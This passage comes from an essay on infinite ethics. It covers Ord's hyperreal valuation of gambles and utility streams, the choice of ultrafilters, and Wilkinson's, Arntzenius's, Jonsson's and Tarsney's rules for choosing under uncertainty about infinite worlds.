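Ord's method does apply to many of those gambles. It goes through the possible utilities in order, multiplying each by its probability. In the St Petersburg gamble, the prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on each contribute 1, and every other utility level contributes nothing:

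0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + …

The partial sums are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and so on. The nth is ⌊log₂ n⌋, which is log₂ n rounded down, so the gamble is worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋. A 50% chance of the gamble is worth exactly half as much.

Hyperreal values also change Pascal's Wager. If heaven is worth 1 a day forever, its value is ω, and a probability p of reaching it is worth pω. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God therefore does worse than someone who wagers outright, so Hájek's objection no longer works. But even a one-in-a-trillion chance of heaven beats every finite good and the St Petersburg gamble. Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical in this sense. His best guess is that the remedy is to limit how much morality can demand of us, so that people may sometimes choose the lesser good.

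The theory also violates the continuity axiom, because any positive real probability of heaven, however small, is better than a St Petersburg gamble. Ord would either drop the axiom or allow infinitesimal probabilities.

Another difficulty is that the gamble has infinite value even though every possible prize is finite. Imagine an immortal person whose only good days are days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each worth 1. The total is exactly ⌊log₂ ω⌋, so this person should be indifferent to exchanging that future for a St Petersburg ticket. Yet the ticket is certain to pay a finite amount, so the person will then regret the exchange. Ord considers denying that a guaranteed outcome can have a value like ⌊log₂ ω⌋, but such values occur naturally in endless futures. He thinks we probably have to give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than all of its possible results. Russell and Isaacs's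 agent, who pays to avoid learning the result of a gamble, would therefore remain a problem for him.

### The grouping of the outcomes

If we add up the St Petersburg gamble by coin tosses instead of utility levels, each toss contributes 1 and the total is ω. But if we count the tosses two at a time, each pair contributes 2 and the total is 2ω, so the same gamble gets two values that differ by an infinite amount.

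Ord acknowledges that other arrangements give incompatible answers. His own arrangement is sensible because it depends only on the probability of each utility, not on whether the player uses coins or a dart. But the method then has problems when the prizes change.

Doubling every prize doubles each contribution, but the contributions now come at 4, 8, 16 and so on, starting one step later. The total is 2⌊log₂ ω⌋ − 2, which is 2 less than double the original. If we triple every prize, the total is 3 or 6 less than triple the original, depending on the ultrafilter. Ord mentions in general terms that doubling the prizes may not double the value.

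Adding 1 to every prize reveals a more serious problem, which Ord does not discuss. The following table compares the running totals.

| Utility levels added so far | St Petersburg | St Petersburg with 1 added to every prize |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 1 | 0 |
| up to 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| up to 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| up to 5 | 2 | 2.75 |
| up to 8 | 3 | 2.75 |
| up to 9 | 3 | 3.875 |

At every power of two, the original gamble has the larger sum, because its next prize has just been included and the matching improved prize is included one level later. Some ultrafilters count the powers of two as a large set, and under those the improved gamble is worth slightly less than the original, although it pays 1 more however the coin lands. Under all other ultrafilters, it is worth almost 1 more. Ord praises the hyperreals for respecting the principle that a gamble is better if it turns out better in every state,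 but this version of the method can violate it.

Ord suggests fixing this by arranging the outcomes from worst to best and integrating over probability from 0 to 1 − 1/ω. Adding 1 to every prize then adds 1 − 1/ω to the value, and doubling the prizes exactly doubles it. Ord hopes that something like this could also be proportional to the probabilities, but the simplest form isn't, because it values half a chance of St Petersburg at half the gamble's value minus ½. Both calculations leave out the best outcomes, with a total probability of 1/ω, but this removes twice as large a share of the prizes when the player has only half a chance of winning them. The first method is therefore proportional to the chance of playing and the second to the size of the prizes, and Ord still lacks a method that is proportional to both.

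### Totals that depend on the ultrafilter

The series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has the partial sums 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. If we count the set of odd places as large, we can ignore the even places, and the sum is ω/2 + 1/2. If we count the set of even places as large instead, the sum is −ω/2. So a future with these values would be infinitely good or infinitely bad depending on which set we count as large, and that choice has nothing to do with anyone's life.

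The most cautious response is to call such sums undefined. The boldest is to pick one ultrafilter, which gives every series a value, but since nobody can specify an ultrafilter, nobody could say what many of those values were. Ord takes a middle course and asserts only what is true on every ultrafilter. The sum of this series is then infinite but smaller in size than ω, and adding 7 to one of its terms raises the sum by 7, but whether the sum is positive is indeterminate because it depends on the ultrafilter.

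Ord also suggests averaging over the ultrafilters. If half of them count the odd places as large and half the even ones, the average for this series is ¼, which several older methods for divergent series also give. The idea is attractive, but he doesn't know how to define the average in general.

For streams of utility, the middle course gives the same ranking as a simple form of the overtaking criterion, under which one stream is better if its running total is ahead from some time onwards. Such a stream is ahead at all but finitely many times, and those times form a large set on every ultrafilter. If the other stream draws level or goes ahead infinitely often, the times when it does so form a large set on some ultrafilter, where the first stream is therefore not better. For example, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is better than 0, 1, 0, 1, … by 1 on some ultrafilters and equal to it on the rest.

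Ord recommends the overtaking criterion to anyone who only wants to rank streams, since it is simpler. The hyperreals are useful for measuring how much better one stream is than another, or for using a stream's value in further calculations. The results of Zame and Lauwers imply that the hyperreals can't fill the gaps in the ranking without an arbitrary choice.

### Delays, units and places

Suppose a future has the values 1, 2, 3, … and we insert a neutral period at the start, so that it becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, … No value has disappeared, but the total falls by ω. Ord replies that we would get the same stream by subtracting 1 from every period of the original, which is worse by the Pareto principle. This reply is correct if a future is just a list of numbers. But if the same people live one period later, nobody loses anything, whereas subtracting 1 from every period makes everyone worse off.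 A theory that took into account who receives the value could treat the two cases differently.

The unit of time matters as well. An endless life worth 1 a day has a total of ω, but if we count by hours, the same life is worth 1/24 an hour and its total is ω/24. This doesn't affect comparisons between lives measured in the same way, but a comparison between an endless life and an endless row of happy planets depends on which units of time and distance we choose. The choice to stop adding at ω is also arbitrary, since ω/2 is larger than every finite number too. Ord compares choosing ω to choosing a particular platinum rod to define the metre.

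The method also has a problem when the values being added are themselves infinite. If every period is worth ω, the natural total is ω × ω, or ω². But the stream 1, 3, 5, 7, … also has a total of ω², because its partial sums are the square numbers, even though its value in every period is finite and therefore lower. Ord would deal with this by letting one region grow in all dimensions at once, instead of totalling each period first and then adding the totals.

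He does the same for value spread through space. He expands a cube or a sphere around some point and treats the values inside it at successive sizes as a sequence. If every unit of volume has value ρ, the cube gives 8ρω³ and the sphere gives (4/3)πρω³. Dividing each by the volume of the same shape with radius 1 gives ρω³ in both cases.

The result depends on the starting point, and space has no natural centre. Suppose one world has a happy life at each of the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on along a line, and a second world has them at −1, −2, −3 and so on. If we start from 0, both worlds are worth ω. If we start from 10, the first is worth ω + 10 and the second ω − 10, and if we start from −10, the values are swapped. We could assert only what is true from every starting point, as expansionism does, but then the worlds would no longer have definite values. Relativity adds the difficulties that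 Wilkinson discusses, and Ord says that the theory needs substantial development before it could apply to a realistic universe.

He does not see any way to apply it to a set of people with no arrangement in space or time. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to compare worlds person by person. In one of Ord's examples, 99 per cent of the people on every planet in one universe are happy and the rest are miserable, while in another universe the proportions are reversed. If each planet has 100 people, and each person's life is worth 1 or −1, adding up planet by planet gives 98ω for the first universe and −98ω for the second. But this depends on how the people are grouped. We could reverse the answer by listing the same people so that the miserable ones filled 99 places in every 100.

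### Reactions in 2026

In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, a 2026 post, the blogger Elias Schmied says Ord's paper relieved his fear that infinite ethics might have no workable solution. Schmied argues that cardinal arithmetic inherently leads to paralysis, and that we should stop using it to measure value. In an email Schmied reproduces, Ord blames mathematical education for making the cardinal rules seem natural for this purpose.

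Schmied still worries that infinite rearrangements and changes of origin alter the total, but he thinks any theory that avoids paralysis will have these problems. However, the overtaking criterion and expansionism had already avoided the basic form of paralysis without any new numbers, so he at first gives the hyperreals too much credit. He partly recognises this when he says that his main conclusion isn't about hyperreals specifically.

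In August 2026, Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* quoted the writer Scott Alexander, who was more cautious. He said that the proposal solves some problems but creates others, including the choice of an ultrafilter.

One reply to Schmied compares the streams 1, −1, 2, −2, … and −1, 1, −2, 2, … Depending on the ultrafilter, either they tie at zero or the first is better by about ω. Putting a zero at the front of both streams turns a tie into an infinite difference, or vice versa. This is a strong objection to picking a single ultrafilter. It has less force against Ord's middle course, which says only that the first stream is at least as good, with or without the zeros.

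Another reader objects that the theory could favour making everyone worse off and moving them around. Suppose people with well-being 2 and 0 alternate along an endless line, which gives a total of ω. If we take half a unit from everyone and rearrange them so that the better-off people fill nine places in every ten, the average per place rises from 1 to 1.3, and the total rises to about 1.3ω. The middle course doesn't help here, because the new arrangement is better on every ultrafilter. Expansionism has the same problem, so anyone who rejects it for this reason should reject Ord's theory too.

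### The value of an untested act

Ord does not apply his method to de Blanc's 2007 agent, so the following is original analysis. The agent can list its hypotheses in the order of their program numbers, multiply each predicted utility by the hypothesis's probability, and treat the sequence of partial sums as a hyperreal number. Every untested act then has an expected utility on any given ultrafilter, even if its possible gains and losses both diverge. This is better than having no values, because if act a yields 1 more than act b under every hypothesis, its value is higher by 1, give or take an infinitesimal, on every ultrafilter.

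Most pairs of acts are not related so simply. Suppose program n has a weight proportional to 1/2ⁿ, and consider the size of the difference between the utilities of a and b under each hypothesis. By the modified version of de Blanc's argument, the largest difference among the first n programs outgrows every computable function. If each difference that set a new record were at most a million times 2ⁿ times the previous record, some computable function would stay above all the records. So infinitely many records exceed that limit. Even weighted by its small probability, a hypothesis that sets such a record outweighs all the earlier ones combined by a factor of at least a million.

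However many hypotheses the agent has considered, there is therefore always another that can overturn the result. If these hypotheses alternately favour a and b, the ultrafilter determines which act is better. A prior could also place each hypothesis that favours a just before its mirror image that favours b, and give the first twice the weight of the second. Act a would then be better on every ultrafilter, but only because of how the programs were numbered.

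Adding up by utility levels, as Ord does, gives different values but has the same difficulty. Both acts keep getting large contributions at higher and higher levels, and de Blanc's assumptions don't determine which act's running total stays higher. Evidence would also be of little use, because if the difference between two acts is infinite, the agent could rule out the first trillion hypotheses, whose combined contribution is finite, without changing which act was better.

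## Choosing under uncertainty about infinite worlds

Overtaking and expansionism can rank many infinite worlds, but people choose between acts, and an act could usually lead to any of several worlds. We therefore also need to rank prospects over infinite worlds.

### Why ranking the worlds is not enough

Suppose the same people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, exist whatever happens, and consider three worlds whose patterns repeat forever.

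| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High world | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed world | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By Pareto, the high world is better than the mixed one, which is better than the low one. This ranking doesn't settle whether to choose the mixed world for certain or a coin toss that gives the high world on heads and the low world on tails. As with the walker's umbrella, we need to know where the middle outcome lies between the worst and the best, and here the gaps on both sides are infinite.

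Wilkinson (2020) points out in *Infinite aggregation and risk* that few rules for ranking infinite worlds measure how good each world is. *Evaluating the Infinite* does measure this, using hyperreal totals, but many of these totals depend on the choice of ultrafilter or on where the counting starts.

### Expected value at each location

Frank Arntzenius suggested a way around the problem in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity* (2014). We calculate the expected value at each location under each of two prospects, then compare the two lists as if they were worlds.

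For example, suppose three people are drowning in a universe with infinitely many other people, and each rescue is worth 1. A boat has an even chance of saving all three or nobody. A rope would certainly save person 1 but can't reach the other two.

| Expected value of the rescue | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Rope | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
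| Difference | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1/2, so we should send the boat. We don't need to know how well anyone else in the universe is doing.

As Wilkinson quotes it, Arntzenius's criterion applies only if the differences have a finite sum whatever order they are added in. This excludes the coin toss, whose expected values differ from those of the mixed world by 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Bostrom and Christopher Meacham have described similar methods, and Wilkinson discusses a common version without the restriction. In that version, the coin toss is better than the mixed world because it gives each person an expected value of 1, and 1, 1, 1, 1, … is better than 1, 0, 1, 0, … by Pareto.

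### Better for everyone but worse in every outcome

Wilkinson's main objection uses the example of a new energy source that would bring a large but temporary benefit. The longer the source took to start working, the longer the benefit would last. The source would also cause pollution that harmed everyone who lived later, with the harm shrinking over time but never ending. The table shows how each person's value would change if humanity used the source.

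| Probability | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 | Persons 4–7 | Persons 8–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 |
| 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected change for each person | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |

Everyone's expected change is positive, so the location-by-location method recommends the energy source. Arntzenius's stricter criterion also recommends it, because the expected changes add up to 1 + 2/4 + 4/16 + 8/64 + …, which is 2. But every possible outcome of using the energy source is infinitely worse than doing without it. In the top row, for example, person 1 gains 2, and each later group loses a total of 1.

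The method therefore violates what Wilkinson calls Guaranteed Betterness: if every possible outcome of one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, the first prospect is better. It also violates stochastic dominance, a stronger principle.

The conflict comes from the order of addition. If we add down the columns first, the total is 2, but if we add along the rows first, it is minus infinity. The total benefit is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, which is the St Petersburg gamble. The expected benefit and the expected harm are both infinite, so the sum depends on the order, as it does in the Pasadena game. If the expected benefit were finite, both orders would give minus infinity, so the example needs a divergent gamble as well as an infinite future.

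Wilkinson defends Guaranteed Betterness by arguing that a decision theory should help us get what we ultimately care about, which for an aggregative theory is a better world. He also argues that the ranking of prospects should depend on how good the possible worlds are. In the top row, person 1's gain exactly cancels the losses of persons 2 to 7, so we can replace all seven changes with 0 and get an equally good world. We can make similar replacements in every row until no change in the table is positive. The location-by-location method then rejects the energy source, although we have only replaced each world with an equally good one.

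One could reply that risks matter because of how they affect each person's prospects, and that everyone here would choose the energy source for their own sake. Wilkinson accepts that some people will find this more convincing than Guaranteed Betterness. Anyone who takes this view will also deny that the ranking of prospects depends only on the ranking of worlds, so Wilkinson's second argument will not persuade them. Ann and Bob's gamble created a similar conflict with only two people, which suggests that the divergent expectation contributes at least as much to the problem as the infinite population does.

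### Taking differences before expectations

Wilkinson proposes adding up the differences within each world first and taking the expectation afterwards. We choose one of the possible worlds as a baseline. For every other world W, we add up its differences from the baseline over all locations to get a lead, D(W), which may be negative. We then compare prospects by their expected lead:

Σ P(W) × D(W)

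Suppose one prospect gives everyone a utility of 1 for certain. The other gives an even chance of world A or world B. The first three people get 2, 2, 2 in A and 0, 0, 1 in B, and everyone else gets 1 in both. If we take B as the baseline and add up each person's difference from it, A is ahead by 5 and the world where everyone gets 1 is ahead by 2. The gamble's expected lead over B is 2.5, so it is better than the certain prospect.

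This rule rejects the energy source because every outcome of using it is infinitely worse than doing without it. Wilkinson derives the rule from stochastic dominance, agreement with ordinary expected value whenever the expected totals are finite, and separability, which means that adding the same values to every world in both prospects doesn't change their ranking.

When the worlds differ by infinite amounts, he uses a stronger rule that compares the gaps between them. Suppose that heads now gives everyone 3 instead of 2. Moving from the low world to the mixed one adds 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and moving from the mixed one to the new high world adds 2, 3, 2, 3, … The upper gap is more than twice as large as the lower one, because 2, 3, 2, 3, … is better than 2, 0, 2, 0, … by Pareto. Compared with the mixed world, the coin toss offers an even chance of gaining the larger gap or losing the smaller one,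 so it is better, and it would still be better if the chance of heads were 40 per cent.

To derive this rule, Wilkinson adds the independence axiom and a second assumption about scaling. The second assumption is that a probability p of a good infinite world, and otherwise a value of 0 for everyone, is exactly as good as the certainty of that world with every value multiplied by p. Both are natural for anyone who accepts expected value in finite cases.

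However, a tiny change in probability can leave the stronger rule with no answer. If heads gives everyone 2, the upper gap is 1, 2, 1, 2, …, which is larger than the lower one, so a fair coin toss is better than the mixed world. But if the chance of heads is slightly below one half, the upper gap must be larger than something like 1.01, 0, 1.01, 0, … for the toss to be better. The upper gap is smaller than this for every odd-numbered person and larger for every even-numbered one, so neither Pareto nor adding up differences can rank the two lists. Wilkinson replies that the location-by-location method fails here too, and that a stronger ranking of worlds, such as expansionism, can provide an answer, which then depends on how people are arranged in space and time.

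### Three claims about a clinic

Jonsson and Peterson's objection about treatments with different cure rates suggests that it will be hard to avoid relying on people's arrangement. Jonsson (2024), in *A statistical view of the infinite utility debate*, presents three claims that cannot all be true in infinite worlds:

- Where individuals are in space and time has no moral importance.
- A high probability of a good outcome is better than a low probability of it.
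- An act can be better than another only if it has some positive probability of leading to a better outcome.

Here is an original example of the conflict, based on Jonsson's clinic with its endless series of patients. Treatment A again has a cure rate of 0.9 and treatment B a cure rate of 0.1. This time, the same patients come whichever treatment is used, and whether A would cure a patient is independent of whether B would.

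| Patients | Expected share | Result with A | Result with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both treatments would cure them | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Only A would cure them | 81% | 1 | 0 |
| Only B would cure them | 1% | 0 | 1 |
| Neither would cure them | 9% | 0 | 0 |

With probability 1, all four groups are infinite, so we can pair each patient whom only A would cure with one whom only B would cure, and have every pair exchange results. This turns A's outcome into B's and vice versa. If it doesn't matter which patient recovers or on which day, making the same exchange in both outcomes can't change which is better. So if A's outcome were better than B's, B's would also be better than A's, which is impossible.

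A therefore has zero probability of leading to a better outcome than B. Yet A is surely the better act, because it gives every patient a far higher chance of recovery. If so, one act can be better than another without having any chance of leading to a better outcome.

We could avoid the contradiction by letting the order of the days matter. A's lead then grows by 0.8 a day on average, and with probability 1 its outcome is better by overtaking. Jonsson's "people at times" use an order of this kind. According to *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, he has also shown that a rule whose discounting shrinks towards zero can compare any two of the endless streams that arise when an agent keeps choosing among finitely many options. If order matters, though, rearranging people can make a world better or worse even if nobody's life changes.

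We could instead deny that A's higher cure rate makes it better. A doctor at a clinic that never closed would then have no reason to prefer A. We might limit the principle about probabilities to acts that affect finitely many people, but it is hard to see why a higher cure rate should stop making a treatment better when the supply of patients is endless.

It seems best to deny that a better act must have some chance of leading to a better outcome. Suppose another clinic has the same cure rates, but A would cure everyone whom B would cure. Pareto then implies that A's outcome is certain to be better. Yet for each treatment, the probability of any given pattern of recoveries is the same in both clinics. If stochastic equivalence holds, only those probabilities matter, so A must also be better in the original clinic. Someone who thinks that a better act must have a chance of a better outcome,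 and that position is irrelevant, must therefore reject stochastic equivalence or Pareto.

### Ignoring what we cannot predictably affect

The same reasoning helps with ordinary acts whose random effects never end. Saving a child may change who is born for the rest of time, but we usually have no reason to think those changes will be good rather than bad. We can then pair each future in which we save the child with an equally likely one in which we don't and everyone else fares the same. The future in which we save the child is better in every pair, even if expansionism can't rank the futures that would actually result.

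Tarsney and Wilkinson use a principle that gives this answer without any matching. For each location and each level of value v, we take the probability that the location has value v under one act, subtract the corresponding probability under the other, and multiply the difference by v. If the sum of these terms is positive whatever order we add them in, the first act is better. In their example, a fair coin determines the result of each act.

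| Act and result | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A, heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Act A, tails | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act B, heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Act B, tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Persons 1 to 3 have an expected total of 3 under act A and 2 under act B. Everyone else has an even chance of 1 or 0 under both acts, so they don't affect the comparison, and act A is better. Act A would still be better if act B gave the others 1 on tails and 0 on heads, because the choice would then affect each of them without changing their chances.

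An agent whose acts change the chances of what happens at only finitely many locations can therefore reason as if those locations were all that existed. Tarsney and Wilkinson think this fits our situation fairly well. Our influence spreads at a limited speed, and the universe will probably become unable to support life as we know it after a finite time. Some versions of the standard cosmological model predict that random fluctuations will keep producing conscious brains forever after that. Our acts may influence which of these brains appear, but we have no evidence about how, so the probabilities we assign to them are the same whatever we do.

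This differs from deciding not to care about the rest of the universe. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) argues that it is hard to explain why an act should get credit for improving the part we can affect if it makes the whole world worse. An additive theory avoids this problem because a gain in the part we can affect is also a gain for the whole.

Even someone who thinks that finite acts make no difference to an infinite world can get some guidance from stochastic dominance. Tarsney considers an agent who is nearly certain that the world's value is plus or minus infinity, but gives some probability to its being finite. Every act then has an undefined expected value. But if two acts give the same chances of plus and minus infinity, and one has better prospects in the finite case, that act stochastically dominates the other.

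### Acts with infinite effects

Some acts might have predictable effects on infinitely many locations, for example by helping humanity survive until it can create new universes or build computers that run infinitely many minds. Tarsney and Wilkinson show that their principle, even with an adjustable baseline, can handle only some of these cases.

| Effect of the act | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Raises the chance of an infinite population with values 1, 1, 1, 1, … from 50 to 51 per cent | better, by an infinite amount |
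| Raises the chance of an infinite population with values 1, −1, 1, −1, … from 50 to 51 per cent | none |
| Changes which people would make up an infinite population with both good and bad lives | none |
| Raises the chance that an infinite population has 2, 6, 2, 6, … instead of 3, 4, 3, 4, … from 50 to 51 per cent | none |

In the top row, a one-point increase in probability outweighs every finite good, which is fanaticism again. In the bottom row, the principle gives no answer, although a rule that uses people's positions could favour the act because its average is higher.

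How serious this is depends on how often real choices have such effects. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that if most of our options were incomparable, we would have good reason to give up the additive theory. They hope the right theory will not have this result, but admit that nobody has found it yet.

### Finite differences with no upper limit

The St Petersburg problem can return even when we can rank every pair of possible worlds. Suppose everyone in an infinite universe has value 1. For each positive integer n, a machine has a 1/2ⁿ probability of raising the first 2ⁿ people from 1 to 2.

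There is no paralysis here. Every possible result is better than leaving the machine off, by Pareto, and a world where eight people gain is better than one where four gain by exactly 4. But the machine's expected lead over doing nothing is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Taking the expected value at each location doesn't help.

| Persons | Chance that each gains 1 | Expected gain for the group |
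|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3–4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5–8 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 9–16 | 1/8 | 1 |

Each result affects only finitely many people, but the machine changes everyone's chances, so we can't reduce the choice to a fixed finite part of the universe.

A half chance of using the machine also has an infinite expected lead, and so does using the machine and guaranteeing a gain for one more person. Taken literally, Wilkinson's baseline rule makes all three options equally good, although his proof doesn't cover comparisons where both expected leads are plus infinity. If another machine independently lowered 2ⁿ people from 1 to 0 with probability 1/2ⁿ, the expected lead of running both would be undefined.

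Uncertainty about the size of the region we can affect could create a similar prospect. A commenter on *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* asks whether anyone can name a limit to that region and be completely certain of it. Without such a limit, the expected effect is finite only if the probabilities of larger regions fall quickly enough.

Tarsney and Wilkinson suggest that options like this may be a greater challenge than infinite value itself, and note that nobody has yet combined the best ideas for evaluating such options with the theories of infinite worlds. Combining them is easy for this machine, because each world's lead is a finite number that we can use in place of its utility. Stochastic dominance then ranks the version with an extra person's gain above the original, and Colyvan's expected differences rank the full machine above a 50% chance of it. We cannot use this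 method if some leads are infinite or some worlds are incomparable.

Bounding utility is harder in an infinite universe than in a finite one. We could apply a bounded function to each world's lead over a baseline world, but the choice of baseline might then determine which risks were worth taking. An empty universe is a natural baseline for finite populations, but no infinite world is an equally natural choice.

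De Blanc's theorem can also apply to an agent in an infinite universe. Suppose each output in his 2007 model represents an infinite world with a finite lead in value over some baseline, and a program can calculate that lead. The lead then meets his conditions for a utility function. If the lead is unbounded, its expected value diverges for every untested act, even though the agent can rank every pair of worlds.
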